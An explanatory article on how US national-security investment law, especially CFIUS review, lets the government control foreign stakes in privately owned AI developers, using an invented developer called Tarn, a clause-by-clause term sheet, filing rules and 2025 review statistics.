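# How governments use national-security law to control privately owned AI developers

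## How can a government control a company it does not own?

A government that owns no part of a company can still decide who may buy its shares, sit on its board or see its technology, and where the company may sell or move. The usual legal ground is national security. American officials first used national-security reviews on makers of specialty steel, ball bearings and aircraft parts. The same powers now apply to AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These companies raise so much money that they draw foreign governments as investors. Their products also have military uses. Elly Rostoum wrote in a 2026 commentary for the think tank CEPA that the Iran war had already brought such models into intelligence analysis, logistics and targeting.

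### What control consists of

Tarn is an invented AI developer. Its founders hold 20 percent of the shares. A cloud company, which rents Tarn the computers it trains its models on, holds 30 percent. A state fund (an investment fund that a government owns or directs) holds 9 percent, and staff and private investors hold the other 41. The founders' shares carry ten votes each, the cloud company's carry none, and everyone else's carry one, so there are 250 votes for every 100 shares. The founders have 200 of those votes, or 80 percent, and the state fund has 9, or 3.6 percent.

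Real developers separate votes from money in much the same way. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share sale created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, and that a separate trust elects most of the directors. When the sale closed in November, Google invested about $10 billion and Broadcom, a supplier of computing equipment, about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Neither company could buy a majority of that shareholder vote because the founders already held one.

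Directors approve budgets, oversee strategy and decide on large corporate changes, so the right to appoint one gives influence even to a shareholder with few votes. An observer attends board meetings but cannot vote. Veto rights are often stronger than the right to appoint either, and they can give a small shareholder a great deal of power. If Tarn promises the state fund, which owns 9 percent of the company, that it will not dismiss a senior executive without the fund's consent, the fund controls Tarn under American law.

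That result comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control*, the definition that binds the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that screens foreign investment there. Control is the power to decide important matters of a company, "whether or not exercised", through votes, board seats, a special share, contracts or other means. The important matters include selling the main assets, closing a research site, approving the operating budget and setting the rules for private technical information. Worked examples accompany the definition:

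- A foreign fund with 7 percent of the votes and a right to terminate the company's significant contracts has control.
- A foreign company with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only standard minority protections does not.
- Nor does one with 20 percent that has signed an irrevocable promise to stay passive.

More than one party can control a company at the same time, so the founders' 80 percent of the votes would not help Tarn's fund argue that it has no control.

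The cloud company's position is harder to classify, because its power comes from contracts. By early 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI but had no right to appoint directors. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and the company reappointed him four days later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began to investigate whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* describes three levels of power: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. The CMA placed Microsoft in the lowest level, though at a "high level" of it, after considering its investment, its supply of computing and its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI's declining dependence on Microsoft's computers was an important factor in that finding.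 The CMA also acknowledged that there is no clear line between material influence and de facto control. This was a competition case about an American investor, but a foreign investor could use the same sources of influence.

An investor can learn a company's secrets without having the power to make its decisions. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer agency, obtained internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) says that some of the cloud companies received advance notice of important decisions, access to core model technology, and confidential financial figures. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and a company involved described them as "the primary vehicle"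 for passing on technology. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic at the time. If Tarn's state fund had rights like these, most of what it had gained would not show up in its share of the votes.

Investment law therefore needs a category for passive stakes, which provide money but give the investor no control, no board or observer seat, no access to private technical information and no say in key decisions. According to the Treasury Department, which chairs CFIUS, the committee may review deals that could give a foreigner control of a company. It may also review deals that give a foreigner no control but do give specified access to information, rights in the company or involvement in its decisions. If the company has sensitive technology, the single board seat in the 13 percent example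 is enough to make a stake reviewable.

State funds have strong reasons to remain passive investors, and large sums depend on their doing so. Since 2025, by CEPA's count, the United Arab Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and Qatar $1.2 trillion, although some of this money may never arrive. Rostoum distinguishes financial participation from technological participation, because the law may let foreign capital in while preventing the knowledge from leaving the country.

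### Five moments at which the law takes hold

The instruments are easiest to tell apart by the event that sets each one off.

| Moment | Instrument | What it could mean for Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner buys in | Investment screening: government review of a share or asset purchase for security risks | The government examines the state fund's purchase and may forbid it |
| A deal goes through on conditions | Mitigation agreement: a binding contract or order that sets security terms | The fund keeps its shares but promises never to seek technical information |
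| The company wants classified work | Special security agreement or proxy agreement | A foreign owner stays on the board behind a wall, or cleared US citizens vote its shares |
| The state itself holds a share | Golden share, or an ordinary government stake | The home government can veto a sale of the company |
| Capital or the company moves abroad | Outbound investment rules, and limits on transferring technology or relocating | The government forbids its own investors to fund Tarn's foreign rival, or forbids Tarn to leave |

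The United States tests companies that handle classified work for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and the two agreements in the third row are ways to satisfy that test. A golden share, often of trivial value, gives a government vetoes or board rights out of proportion to the share's size. It works like the founders' special share at Anthropic, but a government holds it. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the newest American text on investment abroad, is a proposed rule that would make US persons report some deals with foreign companies in listed technologies and would prohibit others.

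Governments combine these instruments, so the categories in the table overlap in practice. Hrishi Hari, a lawyer at Dechert, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that national security regulation "is becoming an integrated system", with the White House using tariffs, export controls or investment review depending on the situation.

### What governments fear

An AI developer's most portable asset is its model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what output a model produces from a given input. Training sets their values by running the model through enormous numbers of examples, which is expensive. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion or $10 billion within two years. The finished weights are a set of files, and a copy works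 as well as the original.

Most leading American developers keep their weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet, but some publish theirs. According to the NTIA, a US government agency that studied the practice, anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards with further training and run it on their own or rented computers, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. The agency also notes that the developer cannot take the weights back, since users can keep sharing copies after the original download page is gone. The same would be true of weights that a foreign investor obtained in secret, so a government would want to act before the investor gets access to them.

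A foreign owner can also acquire a company's know-how, though know-how is harder to copy than a file. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the company HieFo to give up chip-making assets it had acquired from Emcore, another American firm. MLex reported that CFIUS had identified two risks: access to Emcore's intellectual property and expertise, and the diversion of its indium phosphide chips away from the United States. The second risk concerns supply, because a government whose agencies depend on a model, or on the chips it needs, does not want a foreign owner to be able to cut them off.

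User data became an issue in CFIUS reviews of foreign ownership through the case of Grindr, a dating service. In 2019 CFIUS raised concerns that Grindr's Chinese owner could access Americans' personal information, and the owner reportedly decided to sell the company. Much the same concern applies to AI developers, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages.

An owner's leverage over a company's decisions is the vaguest of these fears and may be the most important. The owner could press a developer to favor some customers, drop a line of research or tamper with a product. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Hong Kong company Suirui to undo its 2020 purchase of Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment, because products used in military and critical infrastructure settings might be compromised.

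These cases are much stronger evidence of what officials feared than of actual harm. The President needs only "credible evidence" that a foreign owner might act against national security, not proof that it has done so. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an order was well founded or overcautious, partly because companies' filings with CFIUS are confidential. Courts also offer little check. *Economic Security as National Security* (Takiguchi, 2026) identifies two barriers to judicial review of the merits when a President blocks a deal.

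Technology can also leave the country without anyone buying a stake in the company that developed it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. A developer can do this as a user, so investment screening would not detect it.

### Who owns the company, and whether its product is safe

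Most of the laws in the table apply based on who owns or influences a company, and few based on whether its product is safe. These two concerns are easy to confuse because both are called security.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), CFIUS assesses a deal in three steps, looking at the threat (the buyer's intentions and capabilities), the vulnerability (what about the American business could affect national security) and the consequences if someone exploited that vulnerability. The process starts only if there is a foreign buyer. If American citizens owned all of Tarn and it was about to release a model that helps amateurs make pathogens, investment screening would give the government no power to stop the release. But the government could block a hostile state's fund from buying a quarter of the votes,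 even if Tarn were the most careful developer in the world. Tarn's carefulness would, if anything, give the government more reason to protect it.

The law article *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (2025) describes American powers as sweeping. They allow the government to restrict foreign investment in AI companies and the export of AI systems, both of which limit who gets the technology. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the security of leading AI developers should be a national responsibility and "not a private business decision". Protecting model weights from theft would keep out both foreign spies and criminals who want a model without its safeguards, but it would not stop a developer from selling a dangerous model.

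### How the American system began

The emphasis on ownership dates from the 1970s, when members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, were using their oil money to buy American stocks and bonds, and some in Washington suspected political motives. President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS by executive order on May 7, 1975. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the aim was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". The order, *Foreign Investment in the United States* (1975), told the committee to monitor foreign investment, review cases with major implications for the national interest and propose new rules, but gave it no power to block investments. The committee met ten times in its first five years.

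In the 1980s the Defense Department began bringing cases to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, and officials had to improvise. When a Japanese firm bid for a specialty steel producer in 1983, the department classified the metals, and the bidder withdrew. Another Japanese firm bought a ball-bearing maker in 1985 after agreeing to keep production in the United States. In 1987 a French company bought an American computer division after the seller had moved the classified contracts to its own parent company. The government was therefore using security conditions and special arrangements for classified work before it had any general power to refuse a deal.

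The government's lack of a direct power to block foreign takeovers became hard to ignore in October 1986, when the Japanese company Fujitsu announced that it was buying Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the best-known American chip makers. To stop a foreign takeover, the President would have had to declare a national emergency, or regulators would have had to find an antitrust, environmental or securities violation. The Los Angeles Times (1987) described the argument inside CFIUS as "an unholy war". Some officials saw the purchase as part of a Japanese plan to take over the American information industry, while White House economists worried about who would finance the national debt if Japanese investors felt unwelcome.

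In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which let the President block a foreign takeover if he found that credible evidence showed the foreign owner might act to impair national security and that other laws were not adequate to deal with the threat. An early draft also covered threats to "essential commerce", but Congress removed those words after the Reagan administration objected that they would stretch national security into economic policy. Reagan then delegated the reviews to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which had mostly gathered data but now gave advice that could end a deal. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese aerospace trading company to sell MAMCO, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts, because owning it might have given the Chinese company technology that otherwise required an export license.

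## When can the United States review a foreign stake in an AI developer?

For thirty years after the Exon-Florio amendment, CFIUS had no power over a foreign investment unless the investor gained control of the business. A foreign investor could therefore take a small stake in a sensitive business, sit on its board and read its technical files without CFIUS being able to intervene. Congress closed most of this gap in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, and the detailed rules took effect in February 2020. Whether the newer power covers a particular AI developer depends mainly on export-control lists and on how many people's health or financial data the company holds, and little on the fact that it develops AI.

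### Control, and stakes short of control

CFIUS may review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business, whatever the business makes. A temporary promise not to use that control does not prevent a review. In an example from the 2020 rule, a foreign company buys half of an American company's voting shares and agrees not to vote them for ten years, and CFIUS may still review the purchase.

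CFIUS can review a change in a foreign investor's rights even if the investor buys nothing new. In an example from CustomsMobile's *Title 31*, a copy of the current regulations, a foreign shareholder with 10 percent later receives the right to appoint the chief executive and the chief technical officer, and that change is reviewable. If Tarn, the invented developer, sold shares to the state fund and two years later gave it a veto over senior dismissals, CFIUS could examine the fund's position then.

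For stakes that carry no control, CFIUS has jurisdiction only if the company develops critical technology, runs certain critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data on US citizens. The regulations call such a company a "TID U.S. business", after technology, infrastructure and data. The investor must also receive at least one of these:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
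- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director;
- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares.

CFIUS review has no minimum stake size. A 4 percent stake with a board observer's seat is enough, and advising a decision-maker counts as taking part in the decision. Investors from a short list of allied states are exempt from review of these smaller stakes if their owners and directors meet strict conditions, but CFIUS can still review purchases that give them control.

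Infrastructure matters less than technology or data for a company like Tarn. The regulations give examples such as seaports, pipelines, internet exchange points and the control systems of waterworks, and few AI developers own any of these.

### Are model weights critical technology?

An AI model counts as critical technology only if it is covered by one of the lists that the definition refers to, because the definition has no entry for AI itself. Those lists are the US Munitions List, much of the Commerce Control List (the main list of civilian goods and technology that may need an export license), and the lists of nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under a 2018 export law.

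For a few months, the most powerful models seemed likely to qualify. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, a Commerce Department rule added the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the department's control list, except where the developer had published them. In May, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

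That announcement did not fully settle the matter for CFIUS, because the definition depends on whether an item is on the list and controlled for certain reasons, not on whether the control is enforced. As long as the entry remained in print, a cautious lawyer could treat a very large private model as critical technology. Without the entry, weights count as critical technology only if some other control covers them. It is therefore uncertain whether owning a frontier model, however powerful, is enough by itself to put a developer in this group.

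A developer may qualify for other reasons. Software companies can qualify through their encryption features, and a developer that designs its own advanced chips probably would, because the United States controls exports of such chips. Buying controlled chips from a supplier would not be enough. *CFIUS at 50* (2026), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, advises companies to settle the technology question early in any deal and lists AI model developers among the businesses the firm expects CFIUS to watch.

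The classification also affects what an investor may learn. The regulations define the protected technical information as information about critical infrastructure, or information necessary to develop or produce a critical technology. If Tarn's only critical technology were an encryption module, its methods for training models would fall outside this definition, however valuable they were. An investor without control or a board seat could then receive a private briefing on those methods without making its stake reviewable.

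### What chatbot users type

Personal data offers a firmer basis for jurisdiction. The data must identify individuals and fall into one of ten categories, including health conditions, signs of financial distress, location, and voice or face templates. The company must also either tailor products to a US agency with military, intelligence or homeland-security duties, have held such data on more than a million people at some point in the past twelve months, or aim to hold that much as an integrated part of its main product. Genetic test results count separately, with no minimum number of people.

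On a plain reading of the regulations, Tarn's records of what users tell its chatbot would contain health data and probably financial data. People are counted across categories, so in one of the regulations' examples, a company with financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000 exceeds the one-million threshold. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would exceed it even if only a small fraction of them mentioned their health. The records count even if an outside supplier stores them.

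A large consumer chatbot company probably qualifies, though there are arguments against this. The category for private messages covers only services that exist largely to let users communicate with one another, which a chatbot does not do. None of the worked examples involves a chatbot. The closest concerns a medical device maker that asks five million customers for their medical details, whereas Tarn's users volunteer theirs, but the definition covers data that a company "maintains or collects", whether or not the company asked for it. A developer that serves only businesses and deletes every conversation at once, or that cannot decrypt what it stores, would have a stronger case that it falls outside the definition, unless it tailors its products to a security agency, in which case the threshold of a million people does not apply.

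CFIUS could review a foreign board seat at Tarn because of what the company's users type about their health, even though Tarn's secret training methods might not give CFIUS jurisdiction.

### When the parties have to file

Most filings are voluntary, but two rules require some parties to file at least 30 days before their deal closes. One, in the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, applies when the American company develops a critical technology that it would need a license to export to the investor. It covers a direct investor's stake of any size, provided CFIUS may review the deal. Technology eligible for certain export exceptions, including the main one for encryption, does not trigger the requirement.

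The rule for foreign governments covers all TID businesses, including those that qualify only because of their data. Under the eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, it applies when an investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in the American company and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. If the investor is a fund run by a general partner, the 49 percent threshold applies to the state's interest in that partner.

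The formula for indirect holdings can produce sharp jumps in a government's calculated interest. Suppose a government owns 75 percent of a parent company, which owns 51 percent of an investor. Under the regulations, the parent's majority stake counts as full ownership of the investor, so the government's interest is 75 percent. If the parent owns 49 percent instead, the government's interest is 0.75 × 0.49, or 36.75 percent, and the duty to file no longer applies.

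Tarn's state fund, with 3.6 percent of the votes, is far below the first threshold. Even if it bought every share that staff and private investors own, it would have only 20 percent of the votes, because the founders hold the rest. Founders who keep control through special shares can therefore keep a state fund below this threshold, although CFIUS may still review its stake on other grounds.

CFIUS can waive the filing requirement for a state-connected investor that has cooperated in the past and shows that its government does not direct its investments. According to its August 2026 *Annual Report to Congress*, CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2025. Of the 140 short filings it assessed that year, 51 were mandatory.

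Parties with no duty to file still take a risk by not filing. CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and Trump's 2025 order against Suirui undid a 2020 purchase. In 2025 CFIUS found thousands of deals that nobody had filed, looked closely at 90, opened inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Kirkland & Ellis warns that parties who skip a sensitive filing may have to negotiate years after closing, with little leverage. But A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests that waiting for a formal request after a first inquiry may sometimes make sense, since so few inquiries lead to one.

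### A case from filing to decision

Suppose Tarn's state fund negotiates a board seat and both sides decide to file. They can submit a declaration, a short form with no fee that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, begin a review itself, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form alone. Lawyers call the last answer the "shrug", and it leaves the parties free to close the deal but without the protection of clearance.

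A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If questions remain, CFIUS can investigate for another 45 days, and it normally does so where a foreign government would gain control. In extraordinary circumstances, it can extend the investigation by 15 days. The President then has 15 days to decide any case referred to him. A Tarn filing that began as a declaration and went through every stage, including the extension, could take 150 days, plus the time to prepare the papers. It could take much longer if the parties needed more time, because they can withdraw and refile the notice, which restarts the review period.

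During those weeks CFIUS assesses threat, vulnerability and consequence. For Tarn, the threat would depend on the fund and the government behind it, including their dealings with countries that the US government considers adversaries. The vulnerability would be whatever the new director could see or influence, such as security budgets, user records or plans for the next model. The consequence would be the damage to the United States if a foreign state obtained those records or exploited that influence.

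In July 2026 CFIUS published a guide to the eight kinds of risk it most often finds. They include technology transfer, personal data security, cybersecurity and product integrity, which all clearly apply to AI developers. CFIUS can also call on an office of scientists and engineers, set up within the Treasury in 2025, who assess what a technology can do, how easy it is to transfer and what a foreign buyer would learn from access to it.

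If CFIUS finds no unresolved risk, it clears the deal and the parties gain a "safe harbor", meaning that neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen the case unless someone made a material misstatement or seriously broke an agreement. CFIUS may also clear a deal on conditions set out in a mitigation agreement. If CFIUS finds that conditions would not be enough, it can refer the case to the President, who may suspend or forbid the deal or order the investor to sell. The President must announce the decision publicly. Most investors in such cases withdraw before the President decides.

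An investor has very little recourse in court if the President rules against it. The leading case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects near a US Navy training site in Oregon in 2012, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the statute barred judges from reviewing the President's security judgment, but not the fairness of the procedure. The court did not return the wind farms, but it held that because Ralls had acquired property, the Constitution entitled it to notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond.

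Procedural challenges can also fail. Suirui did not comply with Trump's order to give up Jupiter Systems, and the Justice Department sued to enforce it. According to Kirkland & Ellis, a federal district court has rejected the due-process claims of Suirui's parent company and granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward. The law firm concludes that the practical remedy for an unfavorable outcome is to negotiate with CFIUS.

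### The record in 2025

CFIUS reviewed or assessed 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 in 2024. Kirkland & Ellis compiled most of these figures from successive annual reports, and HSF Kramer counted the presidential decisions.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All filings | 440 | 342 | 325 | 347 |
| Declarations | 154 | 109 | 116 | 140 |
| Notices | 286 | 233 | 209 | 207 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 163 | 128 | 116 | 114 |
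| Notices withdrawn | 88 | 57 | 49 | 61 |
| Notices withdrawn and deals abandoned | 12 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Presidential decisions | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Filings may have risen in 2025 mainly because more deals were counted twice. A deal counts twice if it starts as a declaration and continues as a notice, and CFIUS asked for a full notice after 36 declarations in 2025, up from 17. Those 19 extra requests could account for most of the increase of 22 filings. A notice that is withdrawn and refiled also counts again. Kirkland & Ellis estimates that the 207 notices covered about 170 separate deals.

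Presidential decisions are also a poor measure of how often the government stops an investment. Parties withdrew 61 notices, refiled 51 of them, and abandoned the deals in the other ten. Three of those ten deals ended for commercial reasons. The other seven ended because CFIUS could not find conditions that would resolve its concerns, or because the parties refused the conditions it proposed. Including the two deals that the President prohibited, nine investments failed on security grounds, or about one in twenty of the separate deals. The number of investors who dropped a plan before filing is unknown.

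A presidential order blocking a foreign purchase is not always final. In January 2025, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. After President Trump took office, CFIUS reviewed the purchase again, and it went ahead under a mitigation agreement.

CFIUS cleared 67 percent of deals within the 30 days allowed for a declaration or the first 45 days allowed for a notice. Those limits exclude the more than 120 days in total when government shutdowns stopped the clock.

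Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, followed by investors from Japan with 23 and the United Arab Emirates with 18. Investors from Japan, the Emirates and Canada accounted for the most separate deals, so Kirkland & Ellis inferred that the 33 Chinese notices covered no more than about 15 deals. These counts don't show how many AI developers were involved, because CFIUS sorts American companies by standard industry codes that have no category for AI.

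### Who gets an easier passage

On February 21, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum called the America First Investment Policy. It directs CFIUS to restrict investment in strategic sectors from "foreign adversary" countries, especially China. It also directs CFIUS to make investment easier for investors from allied and partner countries who keep a verifiable distance from those adversaries. The memorandum calls for security conditions that companies can complete within a set time instead of open-ended ones.

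Investors from allied countries with no Chinese connections gain the most from the memorandum. A Gulf state fund can gain too, but it may first have to give up Chinese partners or suppliers, which would give Washington some influence over what the fund does elsewhere. American developers gain a wider choice of foreign investors outside China. The memorandum guides officials in using their powers and does not change the statute, so a later President could reverse it without Congress.

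The Known Investor Pilot Program is the Treasury Department's attempt to build the fast track the memorandum called for. Since May 2025, some of the most frequent filers have been able to fill out a questionnaire before they have a deal to file, giving more information than CFIUS normally requires. Officials can then examine the investor once and concentrate on the American company when the investor files a deal. This should help large funds that buy often, but someone making a single investment would do the extra paperwork for little benefit. Based on the filing record, Japanese and Emirati investors are likely candidates.

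Treasury asked for public comments on the program in February 2026 and was still reviewing them in August. It has confirmed that the pilot does not change CFIUS's jurisdiction or the steps of a review. Kirkland & Ellis leaves open whether investors will save time or just do the same work earlier.

### What falls outside

Developers that American citizens own and control fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, and so do some companies registered abroad. For example, the regulations do not treat a company registered abroad as foreign if Americans own 55 percent of it and the rest belongs to unconnected foreigners, none of whom controls it.

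CFIUS cannot review a foreign company's new AI laboratory in the United States if the company starts it from scratch, because it has not acquired an existing American business, although separate rules cover land near sensitive sites. The 2020 rule gives the example of a foreign company that arranges financing, builds a plant, hires staff and buys the technology it needs. By the same reasoning, a foreign state could set up a developer in San Francisco and hire Tarn's engineers one at a time. However, a start-up that has already incorporated, hired people and rented an office counts as a business, so a foreigner who then buys control of it may face CFIUS review.

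Contracts that transfer no shares are a larger gap. Under the text on GovInfo, a foreign company does not gain control of an American manufacturer by agreeing to buy its entire annual output of armored personnel carriers, or by licensing its technology to build them. Buying only a company's software does not count either. Model weights are files, so a sale of Tarn's weights alone looks much like a software purchase, and the government would have to rely on export controls to stop it. The sale would count if the buyer also took the customer lists, the brand and the web addresses, because together those make up a business. A deal in which a foreign company licensed the weights and hired most of the team would be harder to classify. CFIUS may review any arrangement meant to evade the law, but it would have to show that the parties had this purpose.

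CFIUS treats loans similarly. If a foreign bank lends Tarn billions of dollars and takes its assets as security, CFIUS will not accept a filing on the loan itself until a default or some other event makes it likely that the bank will gain either control of Tarn or equity with the kind of access or board rights that CFIUS may review. If the loan comes with a board seat and a right to dividends, CFIUS can review it from the start.

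## How have Gulf and other state funds bought into AI developers without gaining control?

A foreign state fund can own billions of dollars' worth of an American AI developer without CFIUS being able to review the purchase, as long as the fund takes few rights beyond those of an ordinary shareholder. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia now hold shares in one or more of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The terms of those shares are mostly private, so outsiders have to judge how passive the funds are from the developers' voting rules and the funds' own statements.

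### What makes a stake passive

A foreign minority stake in a company with sensitive technology, infrastructure or data is passive only if it gives the investor no control and none of the three rights listed in the Code of Federal Regulations section *Covered investment*. Those rights are access to private technical information, a board or observer seat, and a part in the company's key decisions.

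A separate exception covers holdings of 10 percent or less, but only those bought solely as passive investments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, CFIUS does not treat buying such a holding as a purchase of control. To meet the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Solely for the purpose of passive investment*, the investor must not intend to exercise control, and must hold neither rights that would amount to control nor any of the three rights above. It must also have no purpose other than passive investment and do nothing inconsistent with it. These conditions apply to holding shares as well as to buying them, so a fund that bought as a passive investor and later began pressing the managers for favors could lose the exception.

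For CFIUS, the size of a foreign investor's stake matters much less than the rights that come with it. In the regulations' examples, a foreign company that buys 7 percent on the open market and asks for no special rights is outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, but one that buys 5 percent and gets one seat on an eleven-member board is not a passive investor.

CFIUS rules are fairly lenient toward funds that invest in successive rounds. For example, if CFIUS has cleared a 4 percent stake that carries some of the three rights and the investor buys another 5 percent a year later, CFIUS can review the second purchase if it brings a new right, such as appointing a director, but not if it only adds shares.

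Funds that split a purchase among themselves may still control the company together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control*, CFIUS considers whether foreign shareholders are related, whether they act together and whether they belong to the same foreign state. In one example, five unrelated foreign investors each own 10 percent of an American company. They control it if they financed the purchase jointly and vote as a block, but not if they have no arrangement with each other.

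### Investing through someone else's fund

A state fund can also invest through an American investment fund, which then buys the shares. The fund's manager is usually its general partner, and the investors who supply most of the money are limited partners. Limited partners can supply nearly all the money without having control. The regulations describe a partnership in which two limited partners hold 49 percent each and the general partner holds 2 percent. The general partner alone has control if it alone makes the important decisions, but all three have control if the limited partners can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards.

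Large investors often want a place on a fund's advisory board. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific clarification for investment funds* lets a foreign limited partner have one without making its indirect stake reviewable, on several conditions:

- The general partner is not foreign and manages the fund exclusively.
- The advisory board cannot control the fund's investments or the general partner's decisions about the companies it has invested in.
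- The foreign partner cannot control the fund by other means, such as choosing or dismissing the general partner or setting its pay.
- The foreign partner gets no private technical information and none of the other rights that make a direct stake reviewable.

A fund with an American general partner can also escape the duty to file, under a related exception in the Code of Federal Regulations.

None of this guarantees a state fund anonymity. *CFIUS Issues Guidance On Disclosure of Information About Limited Partner Investors* (Fagan, Finstuen and colleagues at Covington, 2023) explains that once a deal is under review, CFIUS may demand the name of every limited partner, however small its share and whatever confidentiality the fund has promised. Previously, CFIUS had often accepted a summary from well-known managers in allied countries, at least for partners with less than 5 percent. The parties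 have three days to answer such a request, or two if they filed the short form.

### A term sheet for 4 percent of Tarn

Suppose a second foreign government's fund offers to buy 4 percent of Tarn, the invented developer, from Tarn's staff. Those shares carry one vote each, so the fund would have 4 of Tarn's 250 votes, or 1.6 percent. Tarn is a sensitive business because its chatbot records contain enough health data, and it has also begun designing an advanced chip that counts as critical technology. The fund's country is not on the short list of exempt allies. The fund's lawyers send a draft with eleven clauses, and Tarn's lawyers mark what must be removed for the stake to stay passive.

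| Clause in the draft | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The fund may vote its shares like any other holder | Keep | Voting shares does not count as involvement in decisions |
| 2. It may buy enough in later rounds to stay at 4 percent | Keep | The regulations list this as an ordinary minority protection |
| 3. It receives quarterly accounts and revenue forecasts | Keep | Information about financial performance is not technical information |
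| 4. Tarn tells it when a chip prototype is finished, without details | Keep | A bare notice of a milestone gives no know-how |
| 5. Its engineers attend private briefings on the chip's design | Strike | This is access to private technical information |
| 6. It sends an observer to board meetings | Strike | An observer is enough, even without a vote |
| 7. It may nominate a director, whom the other holders may reject | Strike | The right to nominate is enough |
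| 8. Tarn consults it before licensing the chip design to others | Strike | Consultation counts as involvement in a decision |
| 9. Tarn needs its consent to dismiss the chief executive | Strike | A veto like this gives the fund control |
| 10. It may block a sale of all of Tarn's assets | Keep | The regulations say this protection does not in itself give control |
| 11. It gains an observer seat in two years, if CFIUS agrees | Strike | The later right can make the first purchase reviewable |

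The information rules behind clauses 3, 4 and 5 come from a definition that FindLaw reproduces, along with an example much like clause 4. Tarn's training methods may fall outside that definition, but a careful lawyer would probably strike clause 5 even if the briefings covered nothing else.

Clause 11 is the most disputed. Investors used to buy a passive stake first, so that the company got its money quickly, and ask CFIUS about a board seat later. In May 2023 CFIUS published guidance that, when a filing is mandatory, the parties must file 30 days before the first shares change hands, even if the investor receives its other rights later. Fagan and colleagues point out that this seems to contradict the Treasury Department's 2020 explanation of the rules. They also find it unclear what happens if the parties negotiate the two steps as separate deals, or if the second step never happens.

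Tarn and the fund could also keep every clause and file with CFIUS. Striking the clauses only spares them a review.

### Early refusals and assurances

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt, bought shares in Anthropic in 2021. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the FTX estate sold a holding of roughly 8 percent to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million. A company belonging to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought a large part of the shares. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, citing national security, which was stricter than the law, since Saudi Arabia could legally have bought a passive stake. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) describes a broader early policy, under which Anthropic refused money from the region on security and moral grounds, and says Anthropic later abandoned it.

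In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American businesses, so it had no role in this deal, but the deal raised a familiar fear that American technology would reach China through a foreign partner. The companies signed a binding agreement on the secure use of AI, which they had worked out in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also joined G42's board. A board seat is the kind of right that would make an Emirati stake in an American developer subject to CFIUS review.

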